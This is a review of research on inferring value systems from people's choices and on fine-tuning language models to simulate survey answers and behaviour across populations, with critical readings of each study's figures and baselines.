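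They define the value system of a society as having three parts. The first is a *grounding*, which gives each option a score on each value and is the same for everyone. For train journeys, it might score every route for speed, cheapness and comfort. The second is a set of value systems, each of which is a list of weights that add up to 1. The third is an assignment of every person to one of these value systems. A person's overall score for a route is then

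score = *w*(time) × speed + *w*(cost) × cheapness + *w*(comfort) × comfort,

and the probability of choosing one route over another follows the same exponential rule as in the cooking study. At one extreme, everybody shares a single set of weights. At the other, each person has their own.

To choose between these extremes, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use two measures. *Representativeness* is the share of people's choices that their group's weights predict correctly. *Conciseness* is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups would disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly the same. The algorithm tries to maximise

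conciseness / (1 − representativeness),

while keeping the grounding as faithful as possible to what people regard as faster, cheaper or more comfortable.

The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices and adjusting each group's weights to fit its members' choices. Because this can get stuck on a poor solution, the algorithm also keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes changes one at random, for example by adding or removing a group.

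### What the train travellers wanted

The test data came from 388 people in Switzerland, each of whom chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. These were choices in a survey, so nobody had to pay for the route they picked. With three groups, the results (averaged over ten runs) were:

| Main value | People | Weights for time, cost and comfort | Choices predicted |
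|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

The three groups' weights predicted 84.5 per cent of choices, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single set of weights. The groups also made sense given people's reasons for travelling, which the algorithm had not used. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the group that valued time, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. In the group that valued cost, 16 per cent were on shopping trips, compared with 8 per cent overall. The finding about shoppers is fragile, however, because that group had only 38 people, of whom six were shoppers when we would expect about three.

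In every test, the algorithm found as many groups as it was allowed, from 2 to 12. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three groups themselves. The algorithm's own measure was best with two, but they rejected that number because two groups predicted hardly more choices correctly than one (81.5 per cent).

It is also unclear how much these travellers disagreed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained another model that treated all 388 people as one person and could use the four features of a route freely, without translating them into values. It predicted 96.4 per cent of choices, though some of that may be memorisation, since the models appear to have been scored on the choices they were trained on. Even so, the single set of weights may have missed many choices because three simple values describe train journeys poorly, rather than because travellers want different things.

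The definitions of the values matter as much as the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose and defined the three values themselves, and the travellers never said which route they found more comfortable. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where one route had fewer changes but the other had a shorter wait, the definition allowed the model to rank either as more comfortable. The researchers suspect that this freedom explains why the single set of weights gave comfort 0.99. When they put less pressure on the model to follow the definitions, one set of weights (0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort) predicted 89.5 per cent of choices, more than the three groups' weights did.

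An example in their supplement, adapted here to trains, shows why rankings alone can't determine the weights. Suppose a traveller likes a fast, expensive train best, then a slow, cheap one, and a middling train least. The fast train scores 1 for speed and 0 for cheapness, and the slow train scores 0 and 1. If the middling train scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for cheapness explain the traveller's order, because the totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If it scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for cheapness, no weights can explain that order. In both cases, the trains rank in the same order on speed and on cheapness. The algorithm therefore learns the grounding and the weights together, and a weight means little without the scores it applies to.

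### From predicting choices to acting on them

A model that predicts people's choices well can still be a bad guide to action. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated agents whose weights the researchers knew. In one world, 15 firefighters had to balance following professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The researchers trained the 2025 method on comparisons between recorded courses of action, then trained policies on the rewards it learned.

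The learned value systems predicted 91.5 per cent of the firefighters' preferences in comparisons kept for testing. But the policies trained on them scored 0 on a measure of how well a set of policies covers the good trade-offs between the two values, while policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5. The recorded comparisons contained too little information about the situations that the new policies led to.

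An improved method consults the agents again during training by having them compare examples of the current policies' behaviour. It predicted 96.8 per cent of preferences, and its policies scored 38.8. In a second world, where 28 simulated cars balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort, it predicted 90.8 per cent.

The method still grouped together some firefighters and some cars that had different weights. The firefighters had five different sets of weights, but in eight runs out of ten the method found only four groups. The cars had 14 sets, and it found between four and six groups. Follow-up questions also require people who are available to answer them, so they can't be used with old recordings of drivers.

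*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the weights that individual agents give to different values, partly from demonstrations. One of its simulations uses a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The weights are harder to learn there because the values are correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver who takes it could be in a hurry or short of money.

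### What clustering can and can't say about culture

Clustering groups people who resemble each other in the data, so a researcher doesn't have to assume that everyone in a country or ethnic group shares the same values. With data from several countries, researchers could count how many people from each country were in each cluster. If nationality mattered a lot, the clusters would largely follow national lines. The Swiss study couldn't test this because it covered only one country and recorded nothing about its travellers' cultural background.

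People who make similar choices don't necessarily share a culture. The link with business trips suggests that some of the Swiss travellers differed in their circumstances. Someone who pays for speed on a work trip, perhaps at an employer's expense, might choose the cheapest train on a Saturday. The algorithm would then put the same person in a different group depending on the day of the survey. The driving data has a similar problem, because the same motorist looks different in a traffic jam than on an open road.

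The shared grounding is also hardest to justify in comparisons between cultures. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may not agree on what a value means in practice, much as Hanel and colleagues' volunteers gave different examples of the same values. If two communities disagree about what makes a journey comfortable, a model with one definition of comfort could misrepresent this as a difference in how much they value comfort.

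Clustering would be worth trying on the cooking data, because sharing varied much more within the two groups than between them. An algorithm would probably separate players who shared often from players who rarely did, with both Latino and White players in each cluster. Agents trained on these clusters should imitate individual players better than the Latino-trained and White-trained agents do. If a larger proportion of Latino players than White players fell in the cluster that shared often, the two populations would still differ, and clustering would not explain why.

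## Do language models trained on survey answers reproduce differences between populations?

Language models trained on survey answers partly reproduce the differences between populations. Fine-tuning on these answers brings a model's predictions closer to the real answers of many populations, including some missing from its training data. But most of the improvement comes from learning how people in general answer surveys, and the differences that models predict between populations are often too small or don't follow the real pattern.

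Surveys record what people say, which may differ from what they do. Someone who tells an interviewer that most people can be trusted may never lend a stranger anything. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) make the same reservation about their own results in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. Surveys are still useful because they put the same questions to thousands of people in dozens of countries. Researchers can train a model on some of the answers, test it on countries, questions or whole surveys it has not seen, and compare its predictions with people's actual answers. The cooking study's donation task did not include such a comparison.

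### Teaching a model a distribution of answers

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models on the World Values Survey. In one example, they ask the model how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics, with four options labelled A to D. The model gives each letter a probability of being the next thing it writes. In the survey, 15 per cent of Andorrans chose A ("very interested"), 29 per cent B, 28 per cent C and 28 per cent D. Training moves the model's four probabilities towards these percentages.

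The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all options of

*p* × ln(*p* / *m*),

where *p* is the share of people who chose an option and *m* is the model's probability for it. If 80 per cent of people say yes and the model gives yes and no 50 per cent each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. It falls to 0 when the model also says 80 and 20. A model trained this way has a reason to keep the minority answer, whereas a model trained only on each country's commonest answer would learn to say yes every time.

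To test the result, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 50 per cent of people agree with a statement, 30 per cent are neutral and 20 per cent disagree:

| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
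| Model A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.2 × 1 step = 0.2 |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.2 × 2 steps = 0.4 |

Both models misplace a fifth of the answers, but model B puts them at the opposite end of the scale, so its distance is twice as large. Many studies divide the distance by the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, so that the largest possible value is 1.

### New countries, new questions and new surveys

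Cao and colleagues trained their models on 150 questions in 46 countries, none of them in Africa. They then tested the models on eight African countries, on 11 countries with medium-sized economies, and on 61 new questions about politics. As a control, they also put the name of a random other country in the question. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a scale where 1 means that the predicted and real distributions are identical:

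| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, wrong country named | Fine-tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Medium-sized economies, familiar questions | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Medium-sized economies, new questions | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

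Fine-tuning improved the model's score in every test, and the fine-tuned model did better on new countries than on new questions. Its score also rose from about 0.62 to 0.76 on the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, which was not used in its training. Of the seven models tested, this one gained the most, partly because it started with the lowest score. The average score of all seven on the World Values Survey rose from 0.71 to 0.82.

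With the wrong country named, that average was still 0.79, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on which country the question named. Even a model that predicted every country's answers perfectly would score fairly well with the wrong country named, because people in different countries answer many questions in similar ways. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how populations differ. The benefit of naming the right country is better evidence, and it averaged 0.005 before fine-tuning and 0.026 afterwards. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the benefit was about 0.06 on familiar questions and 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones, so what it had learned about particular countries carried over only partly to new questions.

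A natural baseline is the average of the training countries' answers to the same question. Cao and colleagues report that this average scored only 0.51 in the African countries, which is hard to believe. The fine-tuned model scored 0.83 there when answering for the wrong country, and an average over 46 countries should usually be closer to the real answers than a prediction for one random country. The comparison therefore can't show how much better the model is than averaging.

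In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used almost the same training method for groups within the United States. They trained models on the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people on low incomes, to 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They tested the models on about 500 questions from other rounds of the panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

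Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning cut the Wasserstein distance by 32 to 46 per cent on the first test and by 39 to 42 per cent on the second. The averages in their results table give smaller reductions, of 32 to 40 per cent and 34 to 42 per cent, when compared with the best prompt for each model. They describe the first test as covering unseen topics, but some of its topics, such as gender and leadership, also appear in the training data. The best model's distance on the first test was 0.094, compared with 0.178 for giving every option the same probability and 0.031 for a fresh sample of the same respondents. The model therefore closed a little over half the gap between uniform guessing and the best score that sampling error allows.

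They also checked whether the models used the name of the group. If so, a prediction for people with postgraduate degrees should be fairly close to the answers of college graduates and far from those of people who left school early. Real answers follow this pattern, and so did the fine-tuned model's predictions, even for four levels of education that were not in the training data. The original model's predictions did not. This is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to the group it was given, and not only to answer more like Americans in general.

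### The size and pattern of the differences

A model can respond to a group's name and still get the differences between groups wrong. Cao and colleagues found that their models' predictions varied less from country to country than people's answers did, with or without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning slightly increased the variation in one version of Llama 3 and reduced it in another.

A model can reproduce the right amount of variation between groups but get the direction wrong, for example by swapping the answers of the young and the old. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three scores. *Accuracy* measures how close the model's answers are to each group's answers. *Adaptability* compares how much groups differ in the model with how much they differ in the survey. *Structure* is a rank correlation that shows whether the pairs of groups that are far apart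 in the survey are also far apart in the model. It is 1 if the pairs are in the same order and near 0 if there is no relationship.

They applied these scores to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The groups were narrow, such as married, employed women of a certain age and education in one country. Across 164 tests, the median accuracy score was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. In 157 of the tests, predicting the survey's overall average for every group would have been at least as accurate as using the model. That comparison favours the average, because it is calculated from the real answers. Narrow groups also have few members, so noise in the survey probably lowers the structure score even for a good model. Still, a score of 0.06 means the models reproduced very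 little of the real pattern.

Fine-tuning did not reliably help. da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six of the models towards Germany and towards Mexico, using an earlier method that gives the model a single target answer for each question. The Mexican training moved the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average. But within Mexico, the median adaptability score fell from 0.62 to 0.42, and structure hardly changed. The German training moved the models' average answers further from the German average.

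Da Silva and colleagues tried Cao and colleagues' method, which uses whole distributions, on one small model. It did somewhat better, raising the median structure score from 0.055 to 0.082. With Suh and colleagues' training data, the score fell to 0.032. Those data cover only American groups, while the test covered five countries, so the result shows that learning how Americans differ does not automatically teach a model how people in other countries differ.

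Much larger models without survey training have similar trouble with everyday manners. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each a behaviour such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular situation. The models estimated each society's average rating, and their estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 per cent as much as the real averages.

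The models were also poor at estimating which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages was between 0.23 and 0.33, but it was much higher for kissing and flirting. Asking in the local language helped a little, though no model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

### How much people within a country differ

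A model has to reproduce the disagreement within each population as well as the differences between populations. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this in 12 countries with 21 questions from the World Values Survey. Ziaei fine-tuned models on 15 of the questions and held out the other six, which covered the importance of family, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, whether men make better political leaders, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating can be justified. All 12 countries were in the training data, so the test covers new questions but not new countries.

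The models predicted answers for one respondent at a time, using a description of that person in about 60 words. The descriptions included age, sex, country and religion, and summarised the person's outlook, for example as traditional or trusting of others. Ziaei used 10,000 answers to test eleven models as released and five that she had fine-tuned.

To measure spread, she used *dispersion retention*:

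dispersion retention = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers.

She calculated this for each question in each country and averaged the results. A value of 1 means simulated Kenyans disagree with each other as much as real ones do, and 0 means every simulated Kenyan gives the same answer.

The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3, with 70 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on the survey. It gave the person's exact answer 57.9 per cent of the time, up from 49.7 per cent before, while its dispersion retention fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Two very simple methods put that accuracy in perspective:

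| Method | Exact answers | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| Each question's commonest answer, for everyone | 52.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned Tulu 3 | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Each country's own commonest answer, for everyone in it | 63.2% | 0 |

The 63.2 per cent is slightly inflated, because Ziaei found the most common answers in the same data that she used for scoring. But it shows that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model simulates a population. A program that gave everyone in a country the same answer would be more accurate than all sixteen models, even though there would be no disagreement within its simulated countries.

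The loss of spread was very uneven:

| Country | Exact answers | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| Australia | 57.5% | 0.79 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 |
| Germany | 56.9% | 0.71 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 0.33 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 |
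| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 |

For Nigeria, the model's simulated answers varied 11 per cent as much as people's real answers. If the real answers to a question had a standard deviation of 2 points, the simulated answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so almost every simulated Nigerian would give the same answer. Yet the model was more often right about Nigerians than about Americans.

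A model that makes one best guess per person will inevitably lose some of the spread in answers, because two people with the same description can disagree. Ziaei estimates that guessing the average answer for each description would keep about 31 per cent of the spread. The model's predictions for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than the equivalent estimate for each country, and she concludes that the model discarded information in the descriptions. This doesn't quite follow, because exact-match accuracy is highest when the model guesses the most common answer for each description, not the average one. If most people of every description choose "never", the best guess is "never" for all of them.

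Using the model's best guesses only partly explains the lost variation. When Ziaei instead sampled answers from the fine-tuned model's probabilities, only 3.7 per cent of the answers changed, and dispersion retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The model assigned almost all the probability to one answer per person. It had been trained on pairs of answers, one from the respondent and a different one from somebody else, to favour the respondent's.

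General training had already removed much of the spread before the survey training began. The original Llama 3.1 model, from which Tulu 3 was made, had too much spread (1.22), and about the same amount for the five Western countries as for the other seven. After the first round of training to follow instructions, the spread was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. The survey training lowered these figures to 0.76 and 0.33, which widened the gap. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5, showed almost no such gap, so this kind of training doesn't always produce one.

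Attempts to restore the spread only partly worked. Replacing a random 5 per cent of the answers with answers from an untuned Qwen model raised Nigeria's figure from 0.13 to 0.36 on the data reserved for this test. Ziaei also asked GPT-4o for the probability of each option and drew answers from those probabilities. This restored the disagreement about wife-beating, but it produced twice as much disagreement as it should have about the importance of family, and accuracy fell by 12 percentage points.

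All these figures measure disagreement within countries, not whether the model reproduced the differences between them. A model that answered 7 for every Nigerian and 4 for every Dutch person would show no disagreement within either country but could still have the right gap between them. Ziaei does not report how the model's country averages compared with the real ones across all six questions, so the study leaves this mostly open.

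The exception is the question about wife-beating, where 1 means "never justifiable" and 10 "always justifiable". The fine-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 people in the 11 countries with data. The real answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. The model's answers were right 79 per cent of the time but showed no differences between countries.

### Flattened groups, exaggerated differences

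Even without new training, models prompted with a demographic identity misportray the group and reduce the variety within it, according to Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), whose work Ziaei builds on. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' finding that models pull people's answers towards the centre of their group.

Chen and colleagues argue that the main problem is that models treat identity as more decisive than it is. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, survey respondents' age, sex, education and other details. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers.

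These findings are compatible. The share of variation that a group label explains is

variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

A model that reproduces the average answer of each group can still make the groups look far more different than they are if it understates the variation within them. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 4 and 6, and a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The variance between the groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so the group label explains 20 per cent of the total variance. If a model keeps the averages but halves the standard deviations, the variance within the groups falls to 1 and the label explains 50 per cent. Cohen's *d* doubles from 1 to 2.

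Chen and colleagues also found that the distances between groups were larger in the simulated answers than in the real ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. These ratios may be too high, because each question had only about 100 simulated respondents and very small groups differ a lot by chance, especially when the respondents are spread over many countries. But chance can't explain the result for banks, where the political label explained 67 per cent of the variation. With seven political groups and 100 people, chance alone would produce about 6 per cent.

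In Eriksson and colleagues' study, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. This result may differ from Chen and colleagues' because Eriksson's models estimated the average for a whole society, while Chen's simulated one person at a time. The questions also differed, and manners on a bus are less closely tied to identity than politics is. A company using models to compare two populations could therefore get a difference that is too small or too large, depending on what it asks and how.

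### Are models still closest to Western populations?

In 2023, the usual answer was that language models resemble people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that the resemblance on psychological tasks declined steeply with a population's distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70). Models from that time are now several generations old.

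Later results are more mixed. *SocioBench* (2025) still found lower accuracy for simulated Africans than for simulated Europeans, North Americans and Oceanians. But after Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Ethiopia and Nigeria were among the African countries where it most often picked the majority's answer to familiar questions. In Ziaei's study, the main disadvantage for African countries was the loss of disagreement, not lower accuracy.

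Eriksson and colleagues also asked their four models to rate the scenarios without specifying a society. For three of the models, the answers were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. When the answers were compared with people's actual ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. The models' default answers therefore seem to reflect their estimates of American norms, which differ from the actual norms. Their estimates were more accurate for more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how typical each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios.

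### New data or an old stereotype?

If a fine-tuned model predicts that Egyptians are more religious than Swedes, it may have learned this from the survey or from internet text during pretraining. The cooking study's agents avoid this ambiguity because they learned only from the game records.

One way to check whether fine-tuning created a difference between groups is to ask the model the same question before fine-tuning. In Cao and colleagues' study, naming the right country had almost no effect before fine-tuning, and Suh and colleagues' original model did not respond sensibly to levels of education. Fine-tuning clearly changed the models' responses, but it may have taught them to express what they already associated with each group in the form that a survey requires.

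Success with new countries makes it more likely that the model is relying on its earlier training. Naming the right country raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the African countries from 0.83 to 0.88, even though it had trained on no African survey answers. Any information it had about Egypt in particular must have come from its earlier training. It may have used the answers from Jordan or Lebanon as a guide, but only if it had already learned that Egypt resembles them. A test on unseen populations is therefore a poor way to show that a model learned a population's values from data, though it is a good measure of how useful the model is.

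Education levels are a milder case. Suh and colleagues' model was trained on answers from people who did not finish high school and from college graduates, so it could place most of the other levels between those two if it had already learned their order. It would not need a stereotype of each group.

Associations that a model learned before this training can also survive it. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on the values of groups in Singapore improved on groups they had not seen and on open-ended answers. But the gains were uneven, and some of the models' existing biases grew worse even though every group had equal weight in training.

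A model may also have memorised survey results. The World Values Survey and the General Social Survey are public, so their results may be in its training data. Chen and colleagues point out that this should help it match overall percentages. Testing the model on surveys whose results appeared after its training data ended would rule out memorisation.

Ziaei's descriptions have a different problem. They include ratings of how traditional or open-minded each person is, which the survey's organisers calculate partly from answers to two of her six test questions. Leaving out those two questions did not change her main result. But a model given these descriptions could reproduce a difference between countries without having learned anything about either, simply because the descriptions show more traditional people in one of them.

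The clearest test of whether a model learned from the survey data or relied on stereotypes would change the country labels before training. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on Nigerian and Dutch answers labelled "Group A" and "Group B", and another copy with the two countries' names exchanged, then have both predict answers to new questions. The first copy would have much less besides the data to rely on, though it might guess the countries from the answers. The second would predict Nigerian answers for "the Netherlands" if it had learned from the data, but Dutch answers if it relied on a stereotype. Cao and colleagues exchanged the names only after training, which shows whether a model uses a name but not where it learned what the name means.

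## Do language models fitted to people's choices predict them in new tasks?

Fitting a language model to people's choices improves its predictions in new tasks. Most of the improvement comes from learning how people behave in general, and information about a particular person adds only a little. A model that predicts individuals well can still get the difference between two groups wrong, and few researchers have checked for this.

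Economic games and psychology experiments, unlike surveys, record people's choices, and the same person may take part in several of them. Researchers can therefore fit a model to someone's choices in some tasks and test how well it predicts what they did in another.

### A person as a short list of traits

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, describe each person to a language model with scores for altruism, risk aversion, fairness, trust and strategic sophistication. For example, they tell GPT-4.1 that it is a player with an altruism of 2 out of 5 and a risk aversion of 4 out of 5, then give it the rules of a game and ask for a choice. Each trait has five levels, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles.

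The human data come from MobLab, a platform that teachers use to run economic games in class. They contain 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly university students, in more than 35 countries. The decisions cover ten roles in eight games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $100 to give to a partner who has no say. In the bomb game, a player opens up to 100 boxes and earns a point for each, but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb.

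Jackson and colleagues fitted profiles to the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, and who had made 9,269 decisions in total. They collected ten choices from GPT-4.1 for every profile in every role, and gave each person the profile whose choices were closest to their own. For example, if someone gives $20 in the dictator game and opens 30 boxes, a profile that gives $30 and opens 50 is off by 10 and 20 per cent of the possible range, an average error of 15 per cent.

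Without a profile, the median error was 28.8 per cent. A one-trait profile reduced it to 13.2 per cent, and adding more than three traits helped little. But for 448 of the 1,734 people, no profile came within 10 per cent.

The researchers then held out one role at a time. They fitted each person's profile to their choices in at least four other roles. They then compared the median of the ten choices that the profile produced in the held-out role with the person's real choice. Their benchmark was a machine-learning program that also predicted the choice from the person's other games. The program had an advantage because it had learned from other people's choices in the held-out role.

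| How the prediction was made | Error (benchmark = 1) |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning benchmark | 1.00 |
| Profile fitted to the person's other games | 1.11 |
| Choice of a random player | 1.43 |
| Random number | 1.73 |

The profiles came close to the benchmark without using any human data from the held-out role. Their score is slightly inflated because Jackson and colleagues picked the best number of traits for each role after seeing the results.

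A random player's choice is also easy to beat, because guessing the typical choice is more accurate and requires no knowledge of the person. If choices follow a bell curve, always guessing the median gives an error about 1.41 times smaller than copying a random player does, so the error would be 1.43/1.41 = 1.01 on this scale. If choices are spread evenly over the range, it would be 1.07.

By this rough estimate, making the same guess for everybody would work at least as well as using the profiles. That guess would require human data from the new game, so the profiles are still useful for a game that nobody has played. But the comparison doesn't show that a person's profile from one game helps predict that particular person's choices in another. The researchers could test this by predicting each person's choices from somebody else's profile and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

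A fitted profile isn't a measure of someone's values. Jackson and colleagues tried irrelevant traits, such as how much milk a person takes in coffee, and even one of these reduced the error considerably. Changing any number in the instruction changes the model's choices, which gives the fitting procedure more options. The economic traits fit better than the irrelevant ones and affected four newer models in similar ways, but the researchers warn that a good fit does not establish what motivates people.

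The main analyses pool players from all countries, and Jackson and colleagues leave "new populations" to future research. Even if the 1,734 people with enough games were spread evenly over 35 countries, each country would have only about 50.

### One model for 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model on people's choices, without describing anyone's traits. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with each transcript giving the instructions and then everything one participant did. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on it to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the resulting model Centaur.

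They scored Centaur by the probability it gave to the option that a person actually chose. The percentages here are converted from their published scores and are geometric means over all choices:

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Altered structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
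| New domain | 19% | 15% | none |

The figures are comparable within a row but not between rows, because some tasks offer more options than others.

Binz and colleagues tested the new cover story with an experiment in which people learn by trial and error which choice tends to lead to treasure. The story involved spaceships in the training data and magic carpets in the test. They tested the altered structure with a game of repeated choices between three options with unknown rewards. The training data included games with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The new domain was logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data.

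Fine-tuning helped in every case, and Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted choices well in six other kinds of experiment, including economic games and moral decisions. This is good evidence that a model can learn patterns in human behaviour that hold across tasks. It is much weaker evidence about individuals, because Centaur's predictions use a person's earlier choices in the same experiment, and Psych-101 does not link anyone's records across experiments.

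Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that Centaur understands instructions. According to a news article about their work, *This AI knew answers but didn't understand questions*, they replaced a task's description with "Please choose option A", and Centaur still chose the answers that would have been correct in the original task. The test is somewhat unfair, because no psychology experiment gives such an instruction, and it doesn't account for Centaur's success with magic carpets. But if Centaur can fail to follow an instruction this direct, it might also fail to adjust to a rule change that would alter people's behaviour.

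Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. This matters less to someone who only wants predictions than how widely the predictions hold. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trains smaller models on the same data, Psych-101, and cautions that they are useful only for the kinds of experiment it contains. The models' reliability when outcomes are more extreme than any in the data remains untested.

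Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data are strongly biased towards WEIRD populations, although they include some cross-cultural studies. The records also lack information such as age, personality and social class. So, as with the survey models, a high overall score in Centaur's tests doesn't show whether it predicts people elsewhere equally well, or whether it would reproduce a difference between two populations.

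### Does one task help to predict another?

To test how well a person's behaviour in one task predicts their behaviour in another, researchers need people who have done both. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, recruited 601 US residents and used twelve tasks in four categories: learning which options pay best, weighing risks and delays, learning categories and quantities, and dealing with other people. Each participant did tasks from two of the categories.

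The researchers built their own, smaller Centaur and trained it further to predict someone's choices in one task from a record of another. They then tested it on new people in three ways. It received the person's own record, a different person's record, or no record. Converted into probabilities as before, the results were:

| Task to predict | Own record | Someone else's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
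| Learning which options pay best | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Weighing risks and delays | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Learning categories and quantities | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Dealing with other people | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

A person's own record helped in all four categories, so some individual tendencies carry over. But it raised the probability by at most about four percentage points, partly because the model is also given the person's earlier choices in the new task, which leaves less for the old record to add. The gain between tasks could be even smaller, because these averages may include some predictions within a single task, where a person's own record should be most useful.

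Asano and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the extra training excluded the task to be predicted. The model then did slightly better than their smaller Centaur in nine of the twelve tasks and slightly worse in three. One of those three, in which people divide rewards between themselves and somebody else, is among the closest of the twelve to the cooking study's donation task. The model had learned something about individuals, but it had not learned how generous each person is in a general way that it could apply to a new sharing task.

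### Stated values and actual choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, make choices that match their stated values. None had been fine-tuned on a population's survey answers. Each model filled in a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, then chose between actions in 3,000 situations that people had described on Reddit when asking for advice. Every action expressed one of the ten values, so the researchers could count how often a model chose each value.

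The correlation between declared and chosen values averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 Americans who took the same tests, so the link was weak for both. Each correlation compares only ten values, so chance could have affected it considerably. The people also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 per cent of the time. Still, the results do not support using a questionnaire to predict what either people or models will choose.

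The ten models made almost identical choices, although some had American developers and others Chinese. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of the 47 people's choices. A company that wants its agent to act differently in two countries therefore can't rely on using a model from each country. It has to build in the difference itself, and instructing a model to adopt a value isn't entirely reliable. Four of the models picked the action that best reflected a given value 89 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell when the researchers told them to act as a person who held that value, by up to 6.6 percentage points for one model and value.

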